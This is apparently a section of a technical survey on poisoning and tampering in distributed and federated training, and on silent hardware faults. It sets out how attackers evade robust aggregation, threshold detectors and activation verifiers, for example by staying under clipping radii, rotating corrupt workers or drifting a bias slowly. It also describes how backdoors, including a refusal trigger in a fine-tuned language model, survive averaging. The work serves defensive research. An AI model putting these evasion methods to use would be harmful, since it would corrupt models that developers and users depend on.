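The server still has to combine the momentums, and Karimireddy and colleagues warn against using median-like rules for this. Their example is a distribution of values above 1 with density 3/x⁴, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. A median rule would therefore underestimate the gradient by 16% at every step, and this persistent bias remains however many workers there are, even if all are honest. Language data tend to produce heavy-tailed gradients like these. The researchers also trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. With no attacker present, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and a geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the data in the two most common classes.

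Their alternative, centered clipping, shortens outliers without discarding them. The server starts from v, the combined momentum of the previous step, and computes

v ← v + (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server uses a momentum unchanged if it is within distance τ of v. The server pulls any other momentum toward v until it is exactly τ away, so no worker can move the result by more than τ/n.

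The earlier example had seven values: 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and a corrupt 100. With v = 1.0, their differences from v are −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 99. With τ = 0.5, the server cuts the last difference to 0.5. The differences then sum to 0.7 and average 0.1, so the new v is 1.1.

The formal guarantee is weak at scale. It holds when at most 10% of workers are corrupt, and it bounds the expected squared error by 4,000 times the fraction of corrupt workers times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. With one corrupt worker in 1,024, the bound permits an error about twice the typical distance between honest workers. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant, and the method did far better in their tests than the bound guarantees.

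Those tests used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR10 with 25 workers. Five were corrupt in the "A Little Is Enough" attack and 11 in the inner-product attack. Without momentum, small shifts substantially reduced the accuracy of every aggregation rule, including centered clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centered clipping with momentum finished with accuracy very close to that of a run without attackers.

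### Moving the attack to the clipping center

Özfatura and colleagues argue that this success depended on the attacks' starting point. Both 2019 attacks add a perturbation to the current mean of the honest workers, while centered clipping measures distance from the previous aggregate v. A corrupt vector's distance from v therefore includes both the perturbation and the ordinary change between steps, and clipping shrinks both.

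An attacker can avoid this by starting from v. Corrupt workers can calculate v because they receive the model before and after each update, and the two differ by the learning rate times v. The attack then takes a vector of all ones, removes the part that points along the recent momentum, scales the rest to a chosen length, and adds this perturbation to v. If the chosen length is below τ, the server does not clip the perturbation. The new aggregate contains part of it and becomes the center for the next step.

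Worker momentum helps the attacker by making the perturbation's direction steadier and the attack harder to spot by angle. In one setting with β = 0.9, the corrupt vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with v, compared with 0.2 for the honest average.

With β = 0.99, the setting that had looked safest, five corrupt workers out of 25 lowered accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR10 and by 40% on CIFAR100. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, accuracy fell by 5 to 7%.

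In a large model, the clipping radius τ allows a much more concentrated attack. With a billion parameters and β = 0.99, honest momentums lie about 0.07s × √(10⁹), or 2,200s, from their mean, so τ has to be about that large to avoid clipping them. A corrupt worker can then send v plus a perturbation of length τ in one direction without being clipped, which moves the average of 1,024 workers by about 2.2s in that direction.

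Özfatura and colleagues propose making the center unpredictable. The server divides the workers into small, partly random groups and goes through them one at a time, clipping each group's average and using the result as the center for the next group. With β = 0.9, this restored accuracy to near the level without attackers. It works less well when several corrupt workers land in the same group.

### SafeguardSGD

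Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep a record at the server and use it to exclude workers. At each step, SafeguardSGD does the following:

1. It adds each worker's new gradient to two running sums for that worker, one over a short window of steps and one over a longer window. Each sum restarts when its window ends.
2. For each window, it picks as a reference any worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of all workers' sums.
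3. It excludes every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers and updates the model.

The thresholds grow as the square root of the window length, as does the accumulated noise in honest workers' gradients. The proof needs the short window to show that the loss falls, and the longer one to show that training escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction.

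Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with ten workers, four of them corrupt. They used windows of one and six passes over the data. The corrupt workers shifted the mean by 0.3 standard deviations.

| Method | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD, two windows | 91.8% | 68.0% |
| Zeno, which scores each update on a small set of data | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| Geometric median | 22.0% | 5.8% |
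| Krum | 21.5% | 5.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 21.4% | 6.6% |

Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR10, so the defense removed nearly all the damage. The same paper also presents an attack designed against SafeguardSGD, in which corrupt workers send the reversed gradient multiplied by 0.6. The attack stayed just under the thresholds and lowered accuracy to 89.3% on CIFAR10 and 60% on CIFAR100. At a factor of 0.7, SafeguardSGD began to exclude workers, and accuracy on CIFAR10 recovered.

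The main test shifted every parameter, which makes the tampering easy to detect by distance. Suppose the noise is independent and equal in all d parameters, and the operator sets the threshold at the typical distance between two honest sums. A worker that shifts every parameter by z standard deviations then crosses the exclusion line after about 6/z² steps, which is 67 steps for z = 0.3 and 60,000 for z = 0.01. If the worker shifts only one parameter by 0.01 standard deviations, it takes d times as many steps, or 60 trillion for a billion parameters. Separate sums for each layer would help against tampering with a single layer, but would require many more thresholds.

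The thresholds need to be set with some care, and the automatic procedure in these experiments first ran the task on a worker known to be honest. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the proof assumes a hard limit on gradient noise, which excludes even Gaussian noise, and that permanently excluding a worker is risky. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer the first objection by allowing noise whose length has Gaussian-like tails, which slightly weakens the bounds, but this still excludes the heavy-tailed noise of language data. To address the second, they offer a version that readmits all workers at the end of each long window. This version also withstood the 0.3 shift.

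### When the corrupt workers change

A long memory helps to detect a small bias, but it can also preserve the bias in workers that are now honest. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack on worker momentum in which three workers take turns being corrupt. With β = 0.99, each turn lasts 33 steps. At the start of its turn, the corrupt worker feeds one very large gradient into its momentum, which raises the momentum's error to a chosen vector v. It then adds v to every gradient to keep the error constant. After the turn, the error shrinks by 1% per step, so about half is left when the same worker's next turn begins 67 steps later.

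After the first round of turns, each of the three momentums always contains between half of v and all of it. The server therefore receives three biased vectors and has no honest majority to rely on, even though two of the three workers are behaving correctly. The damage can be arbitrarily large because v can be any size.

On a simple two-parameter problem, the error settled at a higher level when the attack was stronger, which did not happen when the corrupt worker stayed the same. Dorfman and colleagues also trained on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of them corrupt, and randomly chose a new corrupt set at regular intervals. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 steps, but momentum with β = 0.9 still performed well when it changed every 20 steps.

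Their own method, DynaBRO, averages within a step instead of across steps. It draws a random whole number J, with each value half as likely as the one before, and has every worker compute 2ᴶ gradients at the same parameters. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' first gradients, to the averages of the first half of their gradients, and to the averages of all of them. If g₀, g₋ and g₊ are the three results, the update uses

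g₀ + 2ᴶ × (g₊ − g₋).

The factor 2ᴶ compensates for how rarely large J is drawn. The result has as little bias as if each worker had computed about T gradients, but the expected number it computes per step grows only with the logarithm of T. The set of corrupt workers can change between steps without harm, and a filter limits the damage from about √T steps in which it changes partway through. On CIFAR10, the method beat momentum when many workers were corrupt and did slightly worse when few were.

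SafeguardSGD tolerates changes only between windows. Dorfman and colleagues put its longer window at order T^(5/8), or about 1,300 steps in a run of 100,000 if constants are ignored. By the estimate above, a window that long can detect shifts of about 0.07s or more in every parameter. With a shorter window, SafeguardSGD would tolerate more frequent changes but miss more small shifts.

In a datacenter, the most likely cause of such switching is the way training software identifies processes. Each process has a rank, a number within the job, and when a machine fails and the job restarts on a spare, the same rank can end up on different hardware. A history stored by rank would then split one bad chip's bias among several entries and attribute some of it to healthy chips. The operator has to store the history by physical device, for example under its serial number, and keep it across restarts.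 If a worker is a group of accelerators, the operator also needs to log which devices were in the group at each step. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop them from changing identity, which is easy for an operator that owns the machines. Registration does not stop tampered firmware on several machines from taking turns altering gradients according to the step number.

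### Running averages between pipeline stages

SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, applies memory to pipeline parallelism, in which different workers hold different layers. Each stage passes its results, called activations, to the next, and gradients with respect to those activations come back. SENTINEL routes this traffic through trusted verifier machines, which can be ordinary CPUs.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of all workers' activations and another of their gradients. It compares each new vector with the corresponding average using four measures, including mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags a worker if any measure falls too far outside the range of recent values. Five violations lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps remove one violation. All workers must be honest for the first 1,000 training steps, while the verifier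 establishes the normal range.

The main tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, and the paper covers more than 75 attack setups. It measures detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged workers that are malicious with the share of malicious workers that are flagged. The introduction reports F1 scores consistently above 90%, but the scores were 87 to 90% when the attackers mixed different methods. For the four-billion-parameter model, the score was 80% because the verifier missed nearly a third of the malicious workers.

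SENTINEL caught none of the malicious workers that reversed the signs of all their gradient entries, or of a random 1 to 30% of them. The final loss was between 3.89 and 3.99, compared with 3.82 without an attack. At 3.99, the probability the model gives the correct next token is about 16% lower on (geometric) average, so an attacker who wanted a slightly worse model would have succeeded. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks as limited, and it is small compared with the losses of around 10 that cruder attacks caused.

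SENTINEL is also poorly suited to detecting a persistent bias because it compares the output of a single step with an averaged reference. An error well below the noise of one step is therefore just as hard to see at step 10,000 as at step 1. Worker momentum and SafeguardSGD instead accumulate each worker's own output, so a constant error grows relative to the noise.

The bias also enters the average. If a fraction q of a stage's workers add a bias b, the average shifts by qb within about ten steps at the paper's setting of β = 0.9 for activations. The corrupt workers are then (1 − q)b from the average, and the honest ones are qb from it. If all workers have the same bias, the distance is zero. If that shared bias grows by a small amount r at every step, the gap between new values and the average levels off at r/(1 − β), or 10r, even after the total bias has reached 10,000r. The verifier sets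 its thresholds from recent values that it accepted, so the thresholds adapt as well. If tampered code is already running in the first 1,000 steps, its bias becomes part of the baseline.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers that drift toward a fixed target. These attackers replaced their vectors with an old running average, a push toward the target and some noise. SENTINEL caught all of them, but the attack was severe enough to raise the loss to about 7.8 without it. The replacement vectors also contained no information from the current batch. A kernel that adds a slight offset to an otherwise correct result would look far more normal.

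The method does not cover tampering with all-reduce, the operation that sums weight gradients across copies of the model. The verifier never receives weight gradients, so a kernel could corrupt those of its own stage while still passing correct activation gradients to the previous stage.

### The cost of keeping records in a datacenter

All-reduce also makes it hard to keep per-worker histories, because it gives each machine only the sum of the workers' gradients. Worker momentum adds nothing if the operator still averages, because the average of the workers' momentums equals the momentum of the average gradient, and the extra information in the separate vectors is lost.

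For a 70-billion-parameter model, storing one 16-bit vector from each of 1,024 replicas takes about 143 TB. SafeguardSGD needs two sums per replica, and 16 bits are too few for them. In bfloat16, adding a number smaller than about 1/512 of a running total leaves the total unchanged, so rounding could erase the bias that the operator is looking for. Storing both sums for all replicas in a 32-bit format takes about 573 TB.

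The operator could spread the work by having each replica check 1/1,024 of the parameters for all the others. Storing one 16-bit vector for every replica would then take 140 GB on each replica, as much as a second copy of the model's weights. Each replica would send about as much data as in the first half of an ordinary all-reduce, but the operator could no longer reduce traffic on slower links by adding up gradients locally first. The checks would also run on the same machines that may be compromised.

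Compression reduces traffic more than storage. In Li and colleagues' method, each worker smooths its gradient twice with momentum, compares the result with the server's copy, and sends only the largest entries of the difference. The server adds these entries to its copy, but it still stores a full vector for every worker.

A sketch reduces both. Each replica can multiply every entry of its gradient by a fixed random sign, add it to one of 70,000 running totals, and keep only the totals. For 1,024 replicas, the totals take up 287 MB in a 32-bit format. Sketching is linear, so the average of all the sketches is the sketch of the average gradient, and the operator can subtract it from each replica's sketch without changing the all-reduce.

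The sketch is less sensitive than full vectors. When each total covers a million parameters, a test for a bias in an unknown direction needs 1,000 times as many steps. If the noise is independent and the operator knows its size, a shift of 0.01s in every parameter still reaches five standard deviations after about 270 steps, but a shift of 0.01s in a single parameter would take trillions of steps. The sketch also has to be computed by clean code, and it can't detect tampering that happens later, in the all-reduce or the optimizer.

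None of these records helps against a compromise shared by all workers, except partially during a staged software rollout. Operators often install new software on some machines first, so a compromise in that software initially affects only those machines. If half of 1,024 replicas run the new version, the difference between the two halves' average gradients has noise of s/16 per step. In a known direction, the accumulated effect of a 0.01s bias equals the accumulated noise after about 40 steps. The comparison doesn't show which half is wrong, and a difference may also come from rounding in two untampered versions of a kernel.

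## Model poisoning in federated learning

The defenses so far assume that all honest workers draw their data from the same source. Federated learning drops this assumption and trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners. Google uses it for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to a small random sample of clients, which are often phones. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server adds the average of these updates to the shared model.

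A client can send the server any update. The server never sees the client's training data, so it cannot recompute the update to check it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) noted that existing frameworks did not verify that clients had trained correctly. Newer systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server.

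In data poisoning, an attacker who controls a client changes the training examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels, and the normal software then computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Data poisoning is weaker, because the update still has to be one that some set of examples could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can make it 1,000, but a model-poisoning client can send 1,000. A tampered accelerator or kernel can do the same, so this tampering is a form of model poisoning.

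The aim may be untargeted damage, which makes the model worse on all inputs, or a backdoor.

### How backdoors enter and fade

Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied an attacker who trains a copy of the model to contain a backdoor, then enlarges the copy's difference from the current model so that the backdoor survives averaging. One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing normal accuracy. In a word-prediction task, an attacker who controlled eight of about 80,000 clients achieved an average success rate of 50%. Attackers who only poisoned data needed at least 50 times as many clients.

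An enlarged update is easy to notice if the server can inspect it. In these experiments, enlarging the difference 100 times replaced the shared model completely. Smaller factors gave a shorter update and a weaker backdoor, although the success rate often stayed high. The required length also depended on the backdoor. An update of length 37 taught the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "amazing", but the much rarer word "palatable" required a length of 90.

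When the server limited the length of each update to 15, the attack no longer fit under the limit for five of the ten test sentences. It still worked for some of the others if 50 of the 1,000 clients in the round were malicious. Limits strict enough to stop the attack also made the model worse at its main task.

After the attacker stops, honest updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. Early in training this happens quickly, because honest updates are large and agree with one another. Later they mostly cancel out, so a backdoor can last much longer. Backdoors with rare trigger phrases also last longer, because training on other clients' data seldom changes the weights involved. *Neurotoxin* (2022) describes an attack designed for durability. With the attacker active in every other round, its backdoor had a lifespan of 51 rounds, compared with 11 for an ordinary one.

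A tampered kernel can act at every step until the training run ends, so a backdoor that fades without reinforcement is a problem for the attacker only if the operator later trains the model further with clean software.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that most research on untargeted poisoning assumed implausibly strong attackers. They classified attackers by what they can alter, what they know about the model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. They considered two of the eight combinations realistic. In the first, the attacker poisons data once, before training, without seeing the model. In the second, the attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects a compromised device, and alters updates repeatedly.

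Earlier studies of attacks and defenses typically assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were malicious. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. An attacker would still have to hack 100,000 phones to control 0.01% of Gboard's clients.

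They tested these shares on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR10 and Purchase (shopping records). With plain averaging, they report the following accuracies:

| Dataset | Clients in total | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
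| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures come from the paper's introduction and are uncertain, because its results section instead gives a drop of about five percentage points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning.

The model-poisoning column also overstates the safety of plain averaging, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. When 0.01% of clients are compromised, the server selects a malicious client only one to three times per run, but the first malicious update is enormous and ruins the model. Much of the reported accuracy may therefore come from rounds before the attack, and an operator would have to notice the failure and restore an earlier copy of the model to recover it.

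The results with norm clipping are stronger evidence. Norm clipping works like centered clipping with the center fixed at zero, so the server shortens any update longer than τ to length τ. This takes about as much computation as plain averaging. At the realistic shares of malicious clients, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three datasets. The same was true in most settings with 1% malicious clients, but at 10% the attacks were effective.

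One experiment comes close to testing a persistent bias. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than five points under norm clipping and was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. If each update is clipped to norm τ, a fraction q of clients can push the model by at most about qTτ over T rounds, which is only 5τ here. Reaching that limit requires pushing in the same direction every round, but in this experiment the direction changed each round.

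Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied training among up to 100 organizations, such as banks. Data poisoning had no effect there, even with plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning, which they considered impractical because the organizations have contracts and professionally maintained software. A datacenter is more like this setting than like a network of phones. But their argument is little reassurance to a datacenter operator, because an attacker who tampers with a widely used library would reach professionally maintained systems through normal updates.

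They chose untargeted attacks partly because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%.

### Fake clients and a constant direction

Houmansadr later qualified the argument about client numbers. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish real devices that an attacker has taken over, plausibly less than 1% of clients, from fake clients, which can exceed 10% because one computer can emulate many phones. Large services such as Gboard have protections against fake clients, but applications built on third-party software may not. They also describe a mixed attack, in which data from a few compromised devices help the attacker create more convincing fake clients.

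*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tests fake clients whose malicious updates keep a constant direction across rounds. It also examines two earlier attacks on a model trained with trimmed-mean aggregation. One attack reversed more than 35% of the signs in its updates from each round to the next, so its effects partly canceled. The other reversed only about 10% during the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. It later reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

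In the PoisonedFL attack, fake clients push the model in a random direction that is chosen at the start and then kept. If the model stops moving that way, which suggests that a defense is filtering out their updates, they make smaller pushes. With one fake client for every five genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, including norm clipping. In 29 of them, the model ended up close to random guessing or worse.

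This suggests that testing a defense against attacks that keep changing direction will overestimate its strength. It does not refute the earlier result, because the malicious share was more than 100 times larger.

Xie, Fang and Gong also tried to detect clients whose updates kept the same signs, but the attacker could evade this by randomly flipping a small portion of the signs in each round. A running sum like SafeguardSGD's would be harder to evade, because 80% of the bias remains in the sum if the attacker flips a tenth of the signs at random.

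### Corrupt updates and performance on new data

Earlier theory found that corrupt data and corrupt updates do similar harm to a model's fit to its training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies generalization, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. It measures stability, or how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. Less stable training has a weaker guarantee of performance on new data.

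When f of n workers are corrupt, data poisoning adds instability of order f/(n − f). Byzantine workers add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) if they make up a third or more of the total. Ignoring constant factors, these terms are 0.5 and 1 with five corrupt workers out of 15, and about 0.9 and 2.6 with seven. Byzantine workers do more harm because they can see the other updates and adapt to them, whereas a data poisoner has to choose the examples before training starts.

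The proof assumes a bowl-shaped, smooth loss with bounded gradients. It also assumes an aggregation rule that averages the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves. For cases where fewer than a third of workers are corrupt, Boudou and colleagues have only numerical evidence, from a one-parameter problem with 15 workers. Byzantine workers did more harm in that problem too, but it is an open question whether the difference is more than a constant factor.

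The result probably matters less for language-model pretraining, which uses much of its data only once. Boudou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two kinds of corruption led to comparable errors on new data when workers drew fresh examples at every step. The theory does not cover a compromise shared across workers.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Recent work applies these attacks to language models, usually trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B-Chat, this leaves about 17 million parameters to train, and clients exchange only those.

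*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models of about this size for 20 rounds with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. One backdoor made the LLaMA model refuse to answer when a trigger was present. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked in 40 to 91% of cases, depending on the trigger, and two existing defenses barely changed that rate. In a related test, those defenses caught fewer than a quarter of malicious clients on average and excluded about half of the honest ones.

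The malicious updates also resembled one another more than the honest updates did. FedGraph links clients whose updates point in similar directions and looks for clients in unusual positions in the resulting network. It caught 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones.

Chen and colleagues' perplexity results are hard to interpret. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. It was 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging, which is worse than guessing at random from the models' whole vocabulary. Either the fine-tuning damaged the models badly or something was wrong with the measurement.

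*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier to recognize malicious LoRA updates. The classifier may become less reliable in long runs because normal updates change as the model does, and it has to be retrained or adapted for each new base model.

Neither method suits the datacenter cases well. When only one chip is compromised, there are no other malicious updates for its updates to resemble, and when every chip shares the compromise, there are no clean updates for comparison.

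### Federated clients and datacenter workers

A datacenter operator has a large advantage as a defender because it owns the training data. It can inspect the examples and rerun any worker's calculation on the same batch. But the software that selects examples is still a weak point. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) damaged federated models using only correctly labeled data, by having up to 10% of clients train on high-loss examples. They suggest that an attacker could insert the malicious selection code during software development or maintenance. Rerunning the calculation would not reveal this, because each gradient is correct for its batch. The operator would have to compare the examples used with the intended order.

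Datacenter training is also easier to defend because every worker can draw from the same data distribution. Clients in federated learning have different data, so an honest client's updates may differ from the others' in every round, and rules that discard unusual updates lose useful information. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced averaging with a median, word-prediction accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. A datacenter operator can shuffle the data so that honest workers' gradients differ only by noise. A lasting difference between one worker's average gradient and that of the other workers is then evidence of a fault.

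Permanent participation helps both attackers and defenders. In the FEMNIST simulation, the server selected each client an average of 0.7 times over the whole run, so it could not build up a useful history. A datacenter worker takes part in every step, which lets a bias accumulate without interruption. One bad worker among 1,024 is also already ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. But taking part in every step also produces the long record that SafeguardSGD and similar defenses need. If the compromise is isolated, the defender has the advantage when the operator keeps such records, and the attacker has it otherwise.

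No privacy rule prevents a datacenter operator from logging every worker's gradient, whereas secure aggregation in federated learning is designed to make this impossible. This helps the defender only if the operator does log the gradients, since an ordinary all-reduce also returns only the sum. Clipping the norm of each worker's gradient would take far fewer resources than full logging, because it needs only one norm per worker at each step. It would stop a single worker from replacing the model, but not from introducing a small bias.

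Shared software strongly favors the attacker. The 0.01% estimate depends on the cost of breaking into phones separately. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an insider at the app's developer could reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but set this case aside because the insider would probably control the server as well. In a datacenter, one tampered kernel can reach every worker. If it did, norm clipping would limit the attacker's total push over 5,000 steps to 5,000τ instead of 5τ.

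## Faulty chips in language-model training

Defective hardware also produces wrong numbers, but without an attacker directing them, so it shows what small errors do to a training run by themselves. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that such errors occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to these errors.

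### Fifteen rejected machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had worked correctly at first and began to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy machines produced identical bits, and any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

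Because one wrong value soon affects others, the researchers isolated the errors at three levels. They studied single operations by comparing the outputs of each attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a language model's layers) and overwriting the faulty machine's values with the correct ones. They studied single training steps by letting errors spread within a step, comparing the gradients, and then copying the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one. They left the errors uncorrected to study a longer period.

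The machines differed enormously. Three produced no wrong values at all in the first test. The table shows a selection:

| Machine | Wrong values in attention, forward pass | Wrong values in attention, backward pass | Worst gradient error, relative to the true gradient's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.02% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.4% |
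| 14 | 6 in 100 billion | 5 in 10 billion | 3.7% |
| 2 | none | none | 0.2% |

Individual values could be far off. In the worst case on machine 10, the wrong attention outputs differed from the correct ones by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. The gradient as a whole was much more accurate, and its error never exceeded 2% on 12 of the 15 machines.

Machine 14 looks almost healthy in the first test but not in the second. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the first test's comparison of every block, which kept the accelerators waiting. These faults appear more often when a chip is under heavy load.

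In the third test, each pair trained a model of about eight billion parameters for 2,500 steps. The training loss was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines in every pair, but the weights moved steadily apart. The similar losses are fairly strong evidence that the errors did no immediate harm, because each affected model trained on one faulty machine, with no healthy workers to dilute the errors. But the test covered only the first 2.5% of a 100,000-step schedule, and the learning rate was still rising for most of that time.

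Faulty machines did more damage in fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines were about as accurate as those from the healthy machine. But on a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked on three machines. It recovered on two of them, but on machine 6 a spike came near the end of training, and the final model answered no questions correctly. Training on machine 6 also ruined the model for a second task. That machine's gradient errors had been among the smaller ones in the earlier test, so the typical size of a machine's errors was a poor predictor of the damage it could do.

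Three of the same researchers, Pei, Lausen and Karypis, later looked for the conditions that make such errors harmful in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (2025). They trained a smaller model for 5,000 steps on each of 12 faulty machines. With a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy machine's. With a rate ten times higher, one run diverged, and the researchers counted five machines as clearly worse than the healthy one. The higher rate gave a better final loss on healthy hardware, so an operator who tunes only for loss may choose the setting that tolerates faults least.

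### Why the weights drift apart at similar speeds

Ma and colleagues found that the weights diverged at similar rates on most machines, which suggests that hardware errors don't simply add up. If they did, the weights on a machine with a million times as many wrong values should diverge much faster. The clearest example is Machine 13, which matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, after which its weights quickly moved away.

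Their explanation is that training amplifies any small difference. A tiny change in the weights alters the next gradient, which alters the next update, and so on. As a simple model, suppose the difference between two runs grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every k steps. An initial error a million times smaller then needs only about 14 × k more steps to reach the same size, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. Once a fault has started the divergence, the shape of the loss mostly determines how fast the runs diverge.

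This makes divergent weights weak evidence of harm. For comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. On the reading-comprehension task, it disagreed with the original healthy model on 6.7% of questions. The models from faulty machines, apart from the ruined one, disagreed on at most 6.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults changed the answers no more than reshuffling did. That does not fully hold for the science questions, where models from six faulty machines exceeded the reshuffled model's 14.6% and one reached 21.5%. But no model from a faulty machine scored below the healthy model on that task.

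Divergent weights don't show that someone tampered with a run. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and training can amplify these small differences until two healthy runs without bitwise determinism drift apart. The same amplification can hide real tampering, since a small deliberate shift is hard to find among the other differences in the final weights. Comparing the results of one step from identical weights and data is much more informative, and some operators do this by replaying steps.

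Training may not always amplify small errors into large differences. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in one of 16 GPUs while training models of 124 and 355 million parameters. In the plotted runs, the weights stayed close to those of a fault-free run when the defect caused errors in at most 0.5% of steps, but moved steadily away at 1% or more. Perhaps small models amplify differences more slowly, or averaging over 16 GPUs made the rare errors too small to matter.

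### Injected faults and a detector for sudden updates

Real defects are hard to control, so Altenbernd and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used software to flip a chosen bit in an input just before a matrix-multiply instruction ran on the GPU, then restore it afterward. The effect depended heavily on which bit was flipped and in which kernel, but little on the fault's location on the chip. Almost all the harmful faults were flips of exponent bits in the backward pass. Yet the weights changed in every run with faults, even when the loss stayed normal, and a larger change in the weights did not always mean a higher loss.

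In runs by Tyagi and colleagues, by contrast, faults in the forward pass were among the most damaging, while faults in the weight gradients had little effect. Their simulated defects could corrupt a patch or a whole row of a matrix at once, which may explain why their results differ.

Altenbernd and colleagues used the sudden changes that their faults caused to build a detector. At each step, it calculates the typical size of the update in every group of parameters (the root mean square) and takes the largest, R. It raises an alarm when

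change in R since the last step > μ/(α × √ΔG),

where μ is the average change during the early warm-up phase, ΔG is the rise in the gradient's length since the last step, and α sets the sensitivity. They chose α = 0.05. If the gradient's length rises by 1, R has to change by 20 times its usual amount to raise an alarm. If it rises by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. An infinite or undefined gradient length always raises an alarm. The software then computes the step again.

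To test the detector, the researchers trained three models for 10,000 steps. Faults began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

| Model size | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each undetected fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps, and the detector slowed training by only about 1%. However, the test conditions were favorable. The researchers chose the kernels and bits with the most pronounced effects, and they switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt was always correct.

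Xia and colleagues later tested the same detector with faults in about 800 consecutive steps, on models of 0.6 and about one billion parameters. Training without protection failed completely when each fault corrupted 100,000 values, and the detector prevented most of the damage. Faults that corrupted only ten values each were harder to catch but still did lasting harm, and the detector removed only about 40% of the increase in perplexity they caused.

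A persistent bias would barely change the size of the updates. If tampering adds a bias 1% as large as the noise to every parameter's gradient, and the noise is much larger than the true gradient, the typical update under Adam grows by only about 0.1%, spread over a few dozen steps. Tampering that is present from the start also affects the warm-up phase used to set the detector's baseline.

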